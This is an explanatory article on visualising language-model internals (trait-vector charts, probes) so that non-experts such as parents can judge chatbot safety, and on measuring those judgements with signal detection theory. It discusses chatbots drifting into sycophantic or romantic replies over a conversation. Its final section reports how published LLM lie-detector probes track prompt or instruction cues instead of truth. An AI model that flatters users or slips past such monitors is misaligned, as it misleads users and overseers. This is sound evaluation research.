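# How visualising AI internal states shapes non-experts' safety judgements

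## Model internals, non-expert viewers and safety judgements

While a chatbot writes a reply, the AI model behind it computes a great many numbers that users never see. Researchers can record some of these numbers and present them as charts, maps, graphs or sentences. Most of these displays are for specialists who study or debug models. A few are for people without training in machine learning. Seeing a model's internal state might help these people judge whether the model is safe to use.

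Suppose a mother is deciding whether her fourteen-year-old son may use a chatbot that offers emotional support. The chatbot's website shows her a round chart of the kind Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn introduced in *Neural Transparency* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The chart's inner ring has a green sector for desirable traits, a red one for harmful traits and a grey one for neutral traits. Wedges extend from the ring, and a longer wedge means the chatbot is expected to show that trait more strongly. This chart has long wedges for "empathetic" and "truthful", a short one for "sycophantic" (inclined to flatter and agree) and none for "toxic".

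Her case is invented, but many families face the decision. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) draws on a US survey in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. For *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 American parents which uses they would accept. About eight in ten were happy for their teenager to search for information with a chatbot, and 18% accepted emotional support or advice. Between 11% and 23% were not sure, depending on the use. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes another survey, of 572 parents, in which 76% were uncomfortable with AI-powered therapy for their child. Those parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, the chatbot's empathy, a medical professional's recommendation, and privacy. The mother's chart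 covers empathy and perhaps touches on accuracy, but no chart of a model's internal state could show her who stores the conversations.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer revises the lists, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text. Activations change with every input, while the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

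If a model were so small that each activation consisted of two numbers, we could plot each activation as a point on a graph. Suppose polite sentences produced points near (4, 5) and rude sentences produced points near (1, 1). Both numbers would rise with politeness, so neither alone would be "the politeness number". The line from the rude cluster to the polite one would track politeness, and such a line is called a direction. A new sentence at (2.5, 3) would be halfway along the line, and a chart might show it as 50% polite.

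Another sentence might land on (6.5, 0), which is far from both clusters, so it may be nothing like the examples that defined the line. But the nearest point on the line is again (2.5, 3), so the chart would again show 50%. A reading along one direction discards all the other dimensions. The toy model has only one other dimension, but real models use thousands of numbers per position, across dozens of layers.

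### From a model's state to a person's decision

Six steps separate the model's state from the mother's answer. Software reads an activation, turns it into a score or a position in a layout, and draws the result. A designer labels what is on the screen. The viewer interprets it and then acts. An error can enter at any step, and the finished picture may not show it.

This problem is older than charts of AI models. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) uses the word "mirage" for a chart that seems to support a message which a closer look at the data or the analysis would undo. One example uses two normal-looking charts of world energy use by year. The total falls sharply in 2012 because many countries have no record for that year, while the average rises sharply because the remaining countries are rich ones with high consumption.

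The chart can mislead the mother because it is a forecast. Karny and colleagues measured the activation at the last token of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user writes anything. In a follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant and added messages written to draw out romantic replies. These messages raised the model's romance score by 0.37 on average, on a scale where 1 is roughly the strongest expression the researchers could produce. If her son writes about his loneliness for an hour, the chatbot may end up behaving rather differently from what the chart showed her.

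Some of the scores are more reliable than others. The 2025 study tested them with system prompts written to express each trait at an intended level from 1 to 5. For empathy and toxicity, the intended level explained at least 73% of the variation in the score. For hallucination, the tendency to state invented things as fact, it explained 34%. "Truthful" is the opposite end of the hallucination scale, so the mother's reassuring "truthful" wedge rests on much weaker evidence than the "empathetic" one, and its length doesn't show this. The researchers also noticed that shorter system prompts gave more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same.

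Drawing the measurements as wedges adds another distortion, because a wedge widens as it extends. One that is twice as long covers more than twice the area, so a viewer who responds to the amount of colour will overestimate the difference. The names of the wedges can also mislead. Karny and colleagues derived their empathy direction partly from responses to an instruction to show "compassion and genuine care". The wedge shows how close the model's state is to its state when it writes in that manner, but a worried parent could easily mistake this for an ability to care.

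Even if a valid chart shows no "toxic" wedge and the viewer reads it correctly, the chatbot may still be a bad choice for the fourteen-year-old boy. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study in which child-safety practitioners assessed chatbots, distinguishes surface-level safety, which means avoiding prohibited content, from practical safety, which depends on whether a response is likely to improve or worsen a young person's situation. The practitioners found replies that looked appropriate but could still do harm.

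### Safety judgements, trust and reliance

A safety judgement is a conclusion about whether a system will behave acceptably in a given use. A mother makes one if she concludes that a chatbot will not encourage her son to hide his distress from adults. She could reject the chatbot for emotional support but accept it for homework without contradicting herself.

Trust is an attitude, and it is broader than a safety judgement. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Experimenters usually measure it by asking people for a rating. A mother who rates her trust in a chatbot as six out of seven has expressed trust, whether or not she has thought about any particular harm.

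Reliance is behaviour, such as the mother leaving her son alone with the chatbot. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because social barriers kept them from asking a person. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise point out that people may have to depend on a system they trust little. Powell cites a report in which young patients waited an average of four months for an assessment, therapy or a prescription. A parent facing that wait might agree to a chatbot she distrusts.

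Calibrated trust is high when the system is reliable and low when it is not. Suppose one chatbot responds well to nine in ten messages from distressed teenagers, and another to five in ten. A mother who rates her trust in the first at six and the second at two has better calibrated trust than one who gives both a six. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, stress that higher trust is not desirable in itself, although many evaluations of explanations have looked for it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. If the mother trusts the better chatbot because she likes its avatar, she is right by luck, and would trust a worse chatbot with the same avatar just as readily. The ability to tell the two chatbots apart is called discrimination, which researchers can express as a number,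 d′.

When Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK assess an AI system's predictions about skin lesions, the participants barely distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Behavioural evidence is also thin. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A finding that a display "increases trust" is therefore about an attitude, and linking that attitude to safety requires further evidence.

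### Who the non-experts are

A non-expert here is someone without training in machine learning, which includes many people who are experts in something else. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) discusses a clinician who is alerted that a patient is at high risk and must quickly decide whether to intervene. The clinician has deep medical training but knows little about how the model works. The patient has more at stake and, in many designs, gets no explanation. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses "novice users" for people who use AI daily but know little about machine learning. It also lists deployers, regulators and people affected by a system's decisions among those who may need explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers and auditors. Journalists also belong on the list because many people learn about a system through them.

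Non-expert viewers have different decisions to make. According to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), end users want to know whether they can trust an output enough to use it, while policymakers look for accountability and ways to obtain redress. A wedge labelled "honest" in a visualisation of a model's internal state might help a user with one answer, but it gives a regulator little to enforce.

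Ordinary users have reason to want more information. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Only about 10% thought chatbots provide information for evaluating their trustworthiness "to a very great extent", though another 31% chose "quite a bit". This shows a demand for help with judging answers, which does not necessarily mean that people want to look at activations.

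### What exists for them so far

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, November 2026) maps the ways a person can work with a model's internals. Its design space has four dimensions. The first is the kind of interaction, which can be inspecting, steering or editing. Inspecting means reading the internal state without changing it. Steering means pushing the state along some direction, usually by an adjustable amount, so that the model behaves differently. Editing means making a targeted change to the internal representations or the parameters.

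The other dimensions are the part of the model the interface reaches (such as activations or the circuits that carry out a computation), what that part supposedly represents, and what the user wants from it. The user may want to understand the mechanism, audit a system or make a decision. The mother's chart lets her inspect activations that supposedly represent behaviour, to help her make a decision.

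Huang and colleagues place eleven existing interfaces in this space, three of which serve lay users. Two are the MIT charts from 2025 and 2026, which only allow inspection. The third, TalkTuner, also allows steering by showing people what a chatbot has inferred about them and letting them change it. All three work with activations, and none offers editing. The proportion serving lay users is only a rough guide, because the eleven are examples rather than a complete list, and Baez and Pataranutaporn, who co-wrote the paper, also built the MIT charts. Still, the imbalance is plausible, since most of the other tools require users to know what a feature or a circuit is. Huang and colleagues also note that lay users generally prefer signals of a model's confidence and context to an understanding of its internals.

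### The hope and the worry

Showing internals to non-experts could help them notice problems that are not visible in a chatbot's text. A chatbot can give in to a user's mistaken belief without any visible change of tone. If its activations differ when this happens, a display could reveal it. A long red wedge, for example, could alert a parent to something that a friendly trial conversation might never show. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expresses a related hope that work on internals might help experts find and alter representations of harmful concepts such as deception or malice. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a 2024 talk, Viégas argues that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, can make them safer only if lay users have access to it too, and that a dashboard of the chatbot's assumptions about its user can reveal unreliability and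 bias.

However, a display may reassure people without informing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that interpretability techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. One such assumption is that a trait runs along a straight line through the space of activations, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not seem to hold for all features. Even experts can be misled. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* cites a study in which the visual output of popular tools for explaining predictions often gave data scientists a false sense of security. Karny and colleagues recognise this danger in their own design, noting that a chart that indicates low toxicity while the model behaves toxically is worse than uninformative because it misleads people.

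In the 2025 MIT study, people who saw the wedge chart reported more trust in their chatbots than people who did not. Whether the higher trust was an improvement depends on how those chatbots would have treated someone in distress, which a question about trust does not measure.

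## How to test whether a display improves a safety judgement

A better test than an average trust rating is whether people who see the display approve more of the safe systems, or fewer of the unsafe ones, without getting worse at judging the other kind. Average trust would also rise if a chart made every chatbot, safe or unsafe, look a little friendlier. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when truthful ones revealed the bias.

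### Hit rates, false alarms and d′

Signal detection theory describes how people decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people catch an AI system's errors, and it is easily applied to safety judgements too. Suppose researchers show parents a set of chatbots, some safe for a teenager and some unsafe, and ask which ones they would approve. The hit rate is the proportion of safe chatbots that the parents approve, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of unsafe ones they approve. Some researchers count catching a fault as the hit instead, which gives the same d′, the measure of how well people tell safe chatbots from unsafe ones.

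The measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(rate of approving safe systems) − z(rate of approving unsafe ones)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula rests on a simple model of the viewer. Each chatbot leaves her with an impression of how safe it is. Safe chatbots make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and she approves any chatbot that clears her personal threshold. The distance between the two averages is d′. At zero she cannot tell safe chatbots from unsafe ones. At 1, if she had no leaning towards yes or no, she would be right about 69% of the time.

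Her threshold is her response bias, which researchers usually write as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A negative c means she leans towards approval. The table gives invented results for two displays.

| | Safe chatbots approved | Unsafe chatbots approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Display A | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | −0.78 |
| Display B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

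Display A would do well in a trust survey because parents approve far more chatbots with it. But they also approve more of the unsafe ones, and d′ barely changes. If half the chatbots are unsafe, parents make the right decision 57.5% of the time with Display A, down from 60% with no display. Display B doubles d′, and parents are right 70% of the time. They approve fewer chatbots overall with Display B, so it might well come last in a trust survey.

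A change in bias can still be worth having. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI-assisted work. Applied to chatbots, it means that a parent should approve one only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a safe chatbot as from an unsafe one:

β = (share unsafe ÷ share safe) × (stakes if unsafe ÷ stakes if safe)

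The "stakes" are the benefit of deciding correctly plus the loss from deciding wrongly. If half of all chatbots are unsafe, and the stakes are nine times higher with an unsafe one, β is 9 and parents should be very strict. If only one in ten is unsafe, with the same stakes, β falls to 1. A display that made overly lenient parents stricter could therefore protect children without helping parents tell safe chatbots from unsafe ones, although a plain written warning might do the same.

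### Bias and discrimination in experiments

Ordinary measures of performance can miss shifts in bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who had no AI. Their threshold, c, was lower by 0.19, and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone.

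Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to testing whether people can judge an AI system. They recruited high-school graduates to assess a model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. Each person saw the answers either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. One kind was the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before its answer. The first two columns of figures are the published acceptance rates, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

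| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The d′ column doesn't support this, because people did at least as well with the full trace. The two-sided arguments differed in leaving people's bias almost unchanged, while the trace and the one-sided arguments made people more lenient. Even these differences are uncertain, because each condition had 25 participants who judged eight answers each. Every d′ therefore has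 a margin of error of roughly ±0.35, and chance could account for all the gaps.

### What a sound study needs

A study of a safety display has to include both safe and unsafe chatbots. If every chatbot is safe, the study can't measure how often people approve unsafe ones, and a display that leads people to approve everything will get a perfect score. The study also needs several chatbots of each kind. With only one of each, participants might tell them apart by name or writing style rather than by the display.

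Having few judgements can also make d′ impossible to calculate directly. A parent who approves all four safe chatbots has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual remedy, which is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of safe chatbots. This turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The parent's d′ then depends heavily on the correction, so it is better to collect more judgements.

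Researchers also need to establish which chatbots are safe without using the numbers behind the display. For the wedge chart, child-safety specialists could assess each chatbot by reading long conversations with it before seeing its chart. The MIT trait-display studies instead compared people's ratings with the trait scores, so a person who believed a wrong chart would be counted as accurate. Even with an independent assessment, somebody has to decide what counts as safe. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about unfairness, which nobody can detect reliably without first choosing a standard of fairness. Parents and specialists may disagree about whether a chatbot that discusses self-harm openly is dangerous or helpful, so researchers should fix their standard before they collect any judgements.

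The comparison group should see graphics that look just as impressive but contain no useful information. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the display's technical appearance or from the extra time people spend thinking as they look at it. One option is to show each parent the chart of another chatbot, picked at random. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control in tests of written explanations, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of extra text. The judges in those tests were language models, so the design is more useful here than the results. A third group with no display would show whether the graphics affect approval by themselves.

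*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) mentions a study in which even placebo explanations, which contain no real information, made people agree with an AI classifier more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses an experiment in which Lai and Tan tested a visual equivalent. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's verdict with a heatmap, which shades the words that supposedly influenced it, and for one group the shading was random. Lai and Tan ranked the random heatmap above the verdict alone, both for how often people accepted the AI's advice and for how well they did. The random shading contained no information about which reviews were fake, but the AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them defer to it was likely to raise their scores. Without the random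 heatmap for comparison, a researcher could easily have credited the whole improvement from the genuine heatmap to the information in it.

Finally, the study should measure something people do. Participants lose nothing by giving a careless rating, and they may give the answer they think the researchers want. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee, to encourage participants to look carefully. A study of parents could ask them to pick the chatbot their child will use in a supervised session, or to watch a conversation and stop it when they become worried. Both tasks are closer than a seven-point rating to leaving a child alone with a chatbot for months, though neither is quite the same.

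### When attitudes, proxy tasks and behaviour disagree

Many evaluations replace the real decision with a proxy task, an easier exercise that is supposed to predict how well people will make that decision. In a common proxy task, people see an explanation and guess what the AI will decide. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this works with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right three-quarters of the time. Its explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

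In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. They did equally well whether the explanations used examples or ingredient lists, but they trusted the examples more, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that used them. In a second experiment, people judged fat content themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation, and 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with ingredient lists. When it was right, they did about equally well with either. If agreeing with the AI counts as approval, d′ is about 1.10 for the examples and 0.83 for the lists, so people put more trust in the explanation that left them worse at catching errors.

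Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People can't do the proxy task without studying the explanation, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them concentrate harder, eight preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. The same problem could affect tests of safety displays. Parents asked to predict a chatbot's behaviour from a chart will study it closely, but they may not do so when signing up for an app.

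Ratings of understanding are no more reliable. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped people see how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments scored highest, with 83% of responses calling them helpful, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model had written those arguments after the answer was produced, so they could not show how the first model had reached it.

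A display can also lower trust without visibly changing behaviour. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the papers. It flags unsupported claims and relevant findings that the answer left out. The interface shows source evidence rather than activations, but like many safety displays, it is meant to make people appropriately cautious. In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to sources.

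Participants' trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the links, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′). The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between the original and edited drafts. It was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest change. Many participants also blamed the 20-minute guideline and the slow software, and one reported depending on the AI more because there was so little time to check it.

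Martin-Boyle and colleagues raise objections to their own measure. Someone who checks every claim and finds the draft sound will leave it unedited, as will someone who never reads it. Others may have left passages unedited because they expected PaperTrail to flag any problems. Nobody graded the finished texts, so the fall in trust can't be counted as an improvement, and neither could a rise.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

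Researchers who measure behaviour often look for "appropriate reliance", which usually means following an AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. They don't agree on how to score it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, and another ten looked at what people did when the advice contradicted their own first answer. The remaining two looked at whether the technology's influence on people was helpful or harmful.

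If a person and an AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses two measures that depend on disagreement. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the same kind of data, counting accepted correct advice as a hit and accepted incorrect advice as a false alarm. If people switch to correct advice 60% of the time and resist incorrect advice 70% of the time, the hit rate is 60%, the false alarm rate is 30%, and sensitivity (d′) is about 0.78.

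Such measures require people to decide before and after seeing the advice, but asking for the first decision may change the second. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which this two-step procedure improved people's performance, but describes its overall effect on decisions as unclear. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used the procedure. A parent who judges a chatbot before seeing its chart may examine the chart more critically than she would at home, where nobody asks her for a first judgement.

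Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of over-reliance because it judges decisions by how they turn out. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of being right about each case and a person has a 60% chance, and nothing indicates which of them is right in a given case. Following the AI every time is the best policy, yet the usual definition would count one decision in five as over-reliance. They propose comparing people's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and dividing the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

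Guo and colleagues separated how often people follow an AI from how well they judge when to follow it. This changed their reading of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had brought no clear benefit, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but this barely reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from difficulty telling when to follow the AI, which a general warning to trust it less would not have fixed. The size of that loss depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could have done, which is hard to estimate when every question is different, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

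All these measures work best when the advice is a single right or wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed correct answer. They also note that most studies record one-off decisions, although reliance can change with experience. A parent might approve a chatbot for homework, read the conversations for a week, and then supervise less closely or withdraw permission. To score her reliance, researchers would have to follow her decisions over time and judge each one against what she could have known at the time.

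## How activations become scores, labels and sentences

A display for non-experts has to reduce thousands of numbers to something a person can read. The MIT charts use a wedge to show how far an activation lies along a trait vector. Other tools use probes (small classifiers), features that a second network finds without supervision, or a language model that describes the activation in words. These methods support different conclusions about a chatbot, though their results can look equally authoritative.

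### Building a trait vector

Researchers find a trait vector by comparing two sets of answers. For the 2025 chart, Karny and colleagues did this for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They used Claude Haiku 3.5 to write five pairs of opposed system prompts for each trait. In one empathy pair, the first prompt asked for compassion and the second for detachment. Claude also wrote 40 situations for each trait, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama responded to every situation under all ten prompts, giving 400 answers per trait.

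Models don't always follow their instructions, so a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept an answer if it scored above 50 after a prompt for the trait, or below 50 after a prompt for its opposite. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer, and then over all the answers in each group. The trait vector is the difference:

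v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

Averaging should cancel whatever varies from answer to answer, such as the friend or the job, but it keeps every consistent difference between the two groups. If the compassionate answers also tend to be longer, the vector will partly measure length, and the filter can't prevent this because it only checks for the trait. Llama also sometimes refuses to act out harmful traits, which leaves fewer usable answers. Karny and colleagues suspect that this made some of the safety-related vectors less accurate.

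The procedure produces a separate vector for each layer, and the mother's chart would have had different wedges if the researchers had used another layer. They chose the layer whose scores best matched the intended trait levels in a set of test prompts. This was layer 20 in the 2025 system and layer 11 in the 2026 system, for which Karny and colleagues used a larger Llama model and six traits.

### Two ways to measure along the vector

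In the toy model with two numbers per activation, subtracting the rude average, (1, 1), from the polite one, (4, 5), gives a politeness vector v = (3, 4). Its length, written ‖v‖, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Suppose a new sentence produces the activation a = (6, 2). To score it, we first multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives a·v = 6 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 26. We can then divide by the vector's length or by the square of its length:

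a·v / ‖v‖ = 26 / 5 = 5.2

a·v / ‖v‖² = 26 / 25 = 1.04

The first score is a distance along the politeness direction. The second is that distance divided by the length of v. Doubling the length of v without changing its direction would leave the first score unchanged and halve the second.

| | v = (3, 4) | v = (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| a·v / ‖v‖ | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| a·v / ‖v‖² | 1.04 | 0.52 |

The 2026 system uses the second formula because some traits have longer vectors than others, and dividing by the vector's length makes their scores easier to compare. The 2025 paper gives the first formula but then describes the same division, which would turn it into the second.

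Both formulas measure from the point where every activation number is zero, not from the neutral midpoint between the polite and rude groups, which is at 3.9. The average rude sentence, at (1, 1), scores 7 / 5 = 1.4 on the first formula. The MIT charts give one label positive scores and its opposite negative scores, so a politeness chart built this way would show a typical rude sentence as slightly polite. Subtracting the midpoint first would fix this, but the published formulas do not include that step.

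### From a score to the length of a wedge

A parent can't tell what a score of 5.2 means, so the researchers rescale it. In 2025 they had Claude write prompts that would express each trait, or its opposite, "at the highest degree possible". They then divided every positive score by the highest score these prompts produced, and every negative score by the absolute value of the lowest.

Suppose the most polite prompt produces the activation (8, 7), which scores 10.4 on the first formula and 2.08 on the second. Dividing our sentence's score by this maximum gives 5.2 / 10.4 = 0.5 or 1.04 / 2.08 = 0.5, so its wedge extends halfway in both cases. The choice of formula doesn't affect the wedge's length because it changes the score and the maximum by the same factor.

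The choice of extreme prompts affects the length of the wedge. If someone found a prompt that produced (11, 8), the maximum would rise to 13 and the wedge would shrink to 40%, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. Shorter prompts gave more extreme scores, so one-sentence prompts may well have set some of the 2025 maxima. If so, a parent who wrote a careful paragraph would see shorter wedges than one who expressed the same wishes in a line. In 2026 the researchers took their limits from simulated conversations, with the user's messages in ten random orders, to get a more realistic range.

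Each percentage is therefore relative to the strongest example of that trait the researchers happened to produce. A chatbot that scores 60% for empathy and 30% for sycophancy isn't necessarily twice as empathetic as it is sycophantic. If the most sycophantic prompt produced extreme flattery, 30% could still be too much for a teenager.

### What the validation tests

For the 2025 check against intended trait levels, Claude wrote 25 new system prompts per trait, five for each level. The table gives R², the proportion of variation in the scores that the levels explain. The last column, calculated from R², shows how much knowing the level reduces the typical error in predicting a score.

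| Trait | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 | 48–68% |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 | 34% |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 19% |

The chart shows all eight in the same way. In 2026, with 100 test prompts per trait, R² was at least 0.90 for empathy, toxicity, romance, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. The fit for sycophancy was much better than before, but hallucination was no longer tested, so there is no evidence that the newer method measures it better. In both studies the researchers used the same test to choose the layer and to report the fit, which probably makes the figures slightly too favourable.

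A high R² shows that the score follows the level of a trait that a system prompt requests. It doesn't show that the chatbot behaves accordingly, because nobody compared the scores with ratings of its replies. For the 2026 study, three people read 60 of the test prompts and guessed the intended levels to within about one point on a ten-point scale, which confirms that the prompts were well written. But a score that only responded to words like "compassion" in the prompt could also get a high R². Parents most need help with prompts that produce a trait nobody asked for, such as "be supportive" leading to flattery, and the test included none of these.

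The simulated conversations in the 2026 study were a harder test. Messages designed to draw out empathy from an ordinary assistant raised its empathy score by 0.66, but those designed to draw out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages didn't make the model flatter the user, or the score didn't detect the flattery. Determining which would require ratings of the replies.

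The same difficulty arises with one participant, who described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Yet the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat the mismatch as the participant's mistake. But the replies may really have been kind, and a score with no fixed neutral point could easily be negative anyway.

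Steering models with trait vectors gives better evidence that the vectors capture something real. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which calls trait vectors "persona vectors", compared real vectors with random directions and with vectors built from the same answers with their labels shuffled. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect on the model's behaviour as the random and shuffled ones, which barely changed it.

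Persona vectors may capture how a model talks more than how it acts. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a model while it played economic games. An altruism vector clearly changed its actions. When the model could give another player any part of $100, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the vector. In a game where the other player had betrayed the model's trust, a forgiveness vector made its explanations sound more forgiving but its choices less so. It wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. The "empathetic" wedge on the mother's chart might similarly reflect warm phrasing that has little to do with the quality of the advice.

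Sun and Zhang also found that steering away from altruism had weak and sometimes reversed effects, so altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line. The MIT charts show each trait and an opposite as two ends of one line. They label a negative sycophancy score "honest", for example, although a chatbot that never flatters can still give false information.

### Probes and what they detect

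A probe learns to recognise a property from labelled examples. The usual kind multiplies each activation number by a learned weight, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

In the toy model, training might produce the weights w = (0.3, 0.4) and the constant b = −1.95. The midpoint between the polite and rude groups then gets a probability of 50%, and the sentence at (6, 2) gets 66%. The constant gives the probe a sensible dividing line, which the trait scores lack, but probes generally need more labelled data. TalkTuner uses probes to make its guesses about users.

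A probe can do well on its training examples by detecting something that merely accompanies the property it is named for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth or deception. Language models answered factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes rated a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one between 86% and 94% of the time.

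But all the true answers came with the assistant's system prompt and all the false ones with a character's, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, one probe's accuracy fell from 90% to 33% and another's from 86% to 44%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

Another test separated truth from following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. One answer, "(13)", was correct but had the wrong brackets, and the other, "[11]", was wrong but had the right ones. All but one of the published probes did worse than chance, so they tended to rate the false answer that followed the instructions as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe with extra examples in which the instructions called for a false answer, and it scored 98% on the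 character test. They expect other accidental associations to remain, because one older probe passed their extra tests almost perfectly on a different model and still failed the character test.

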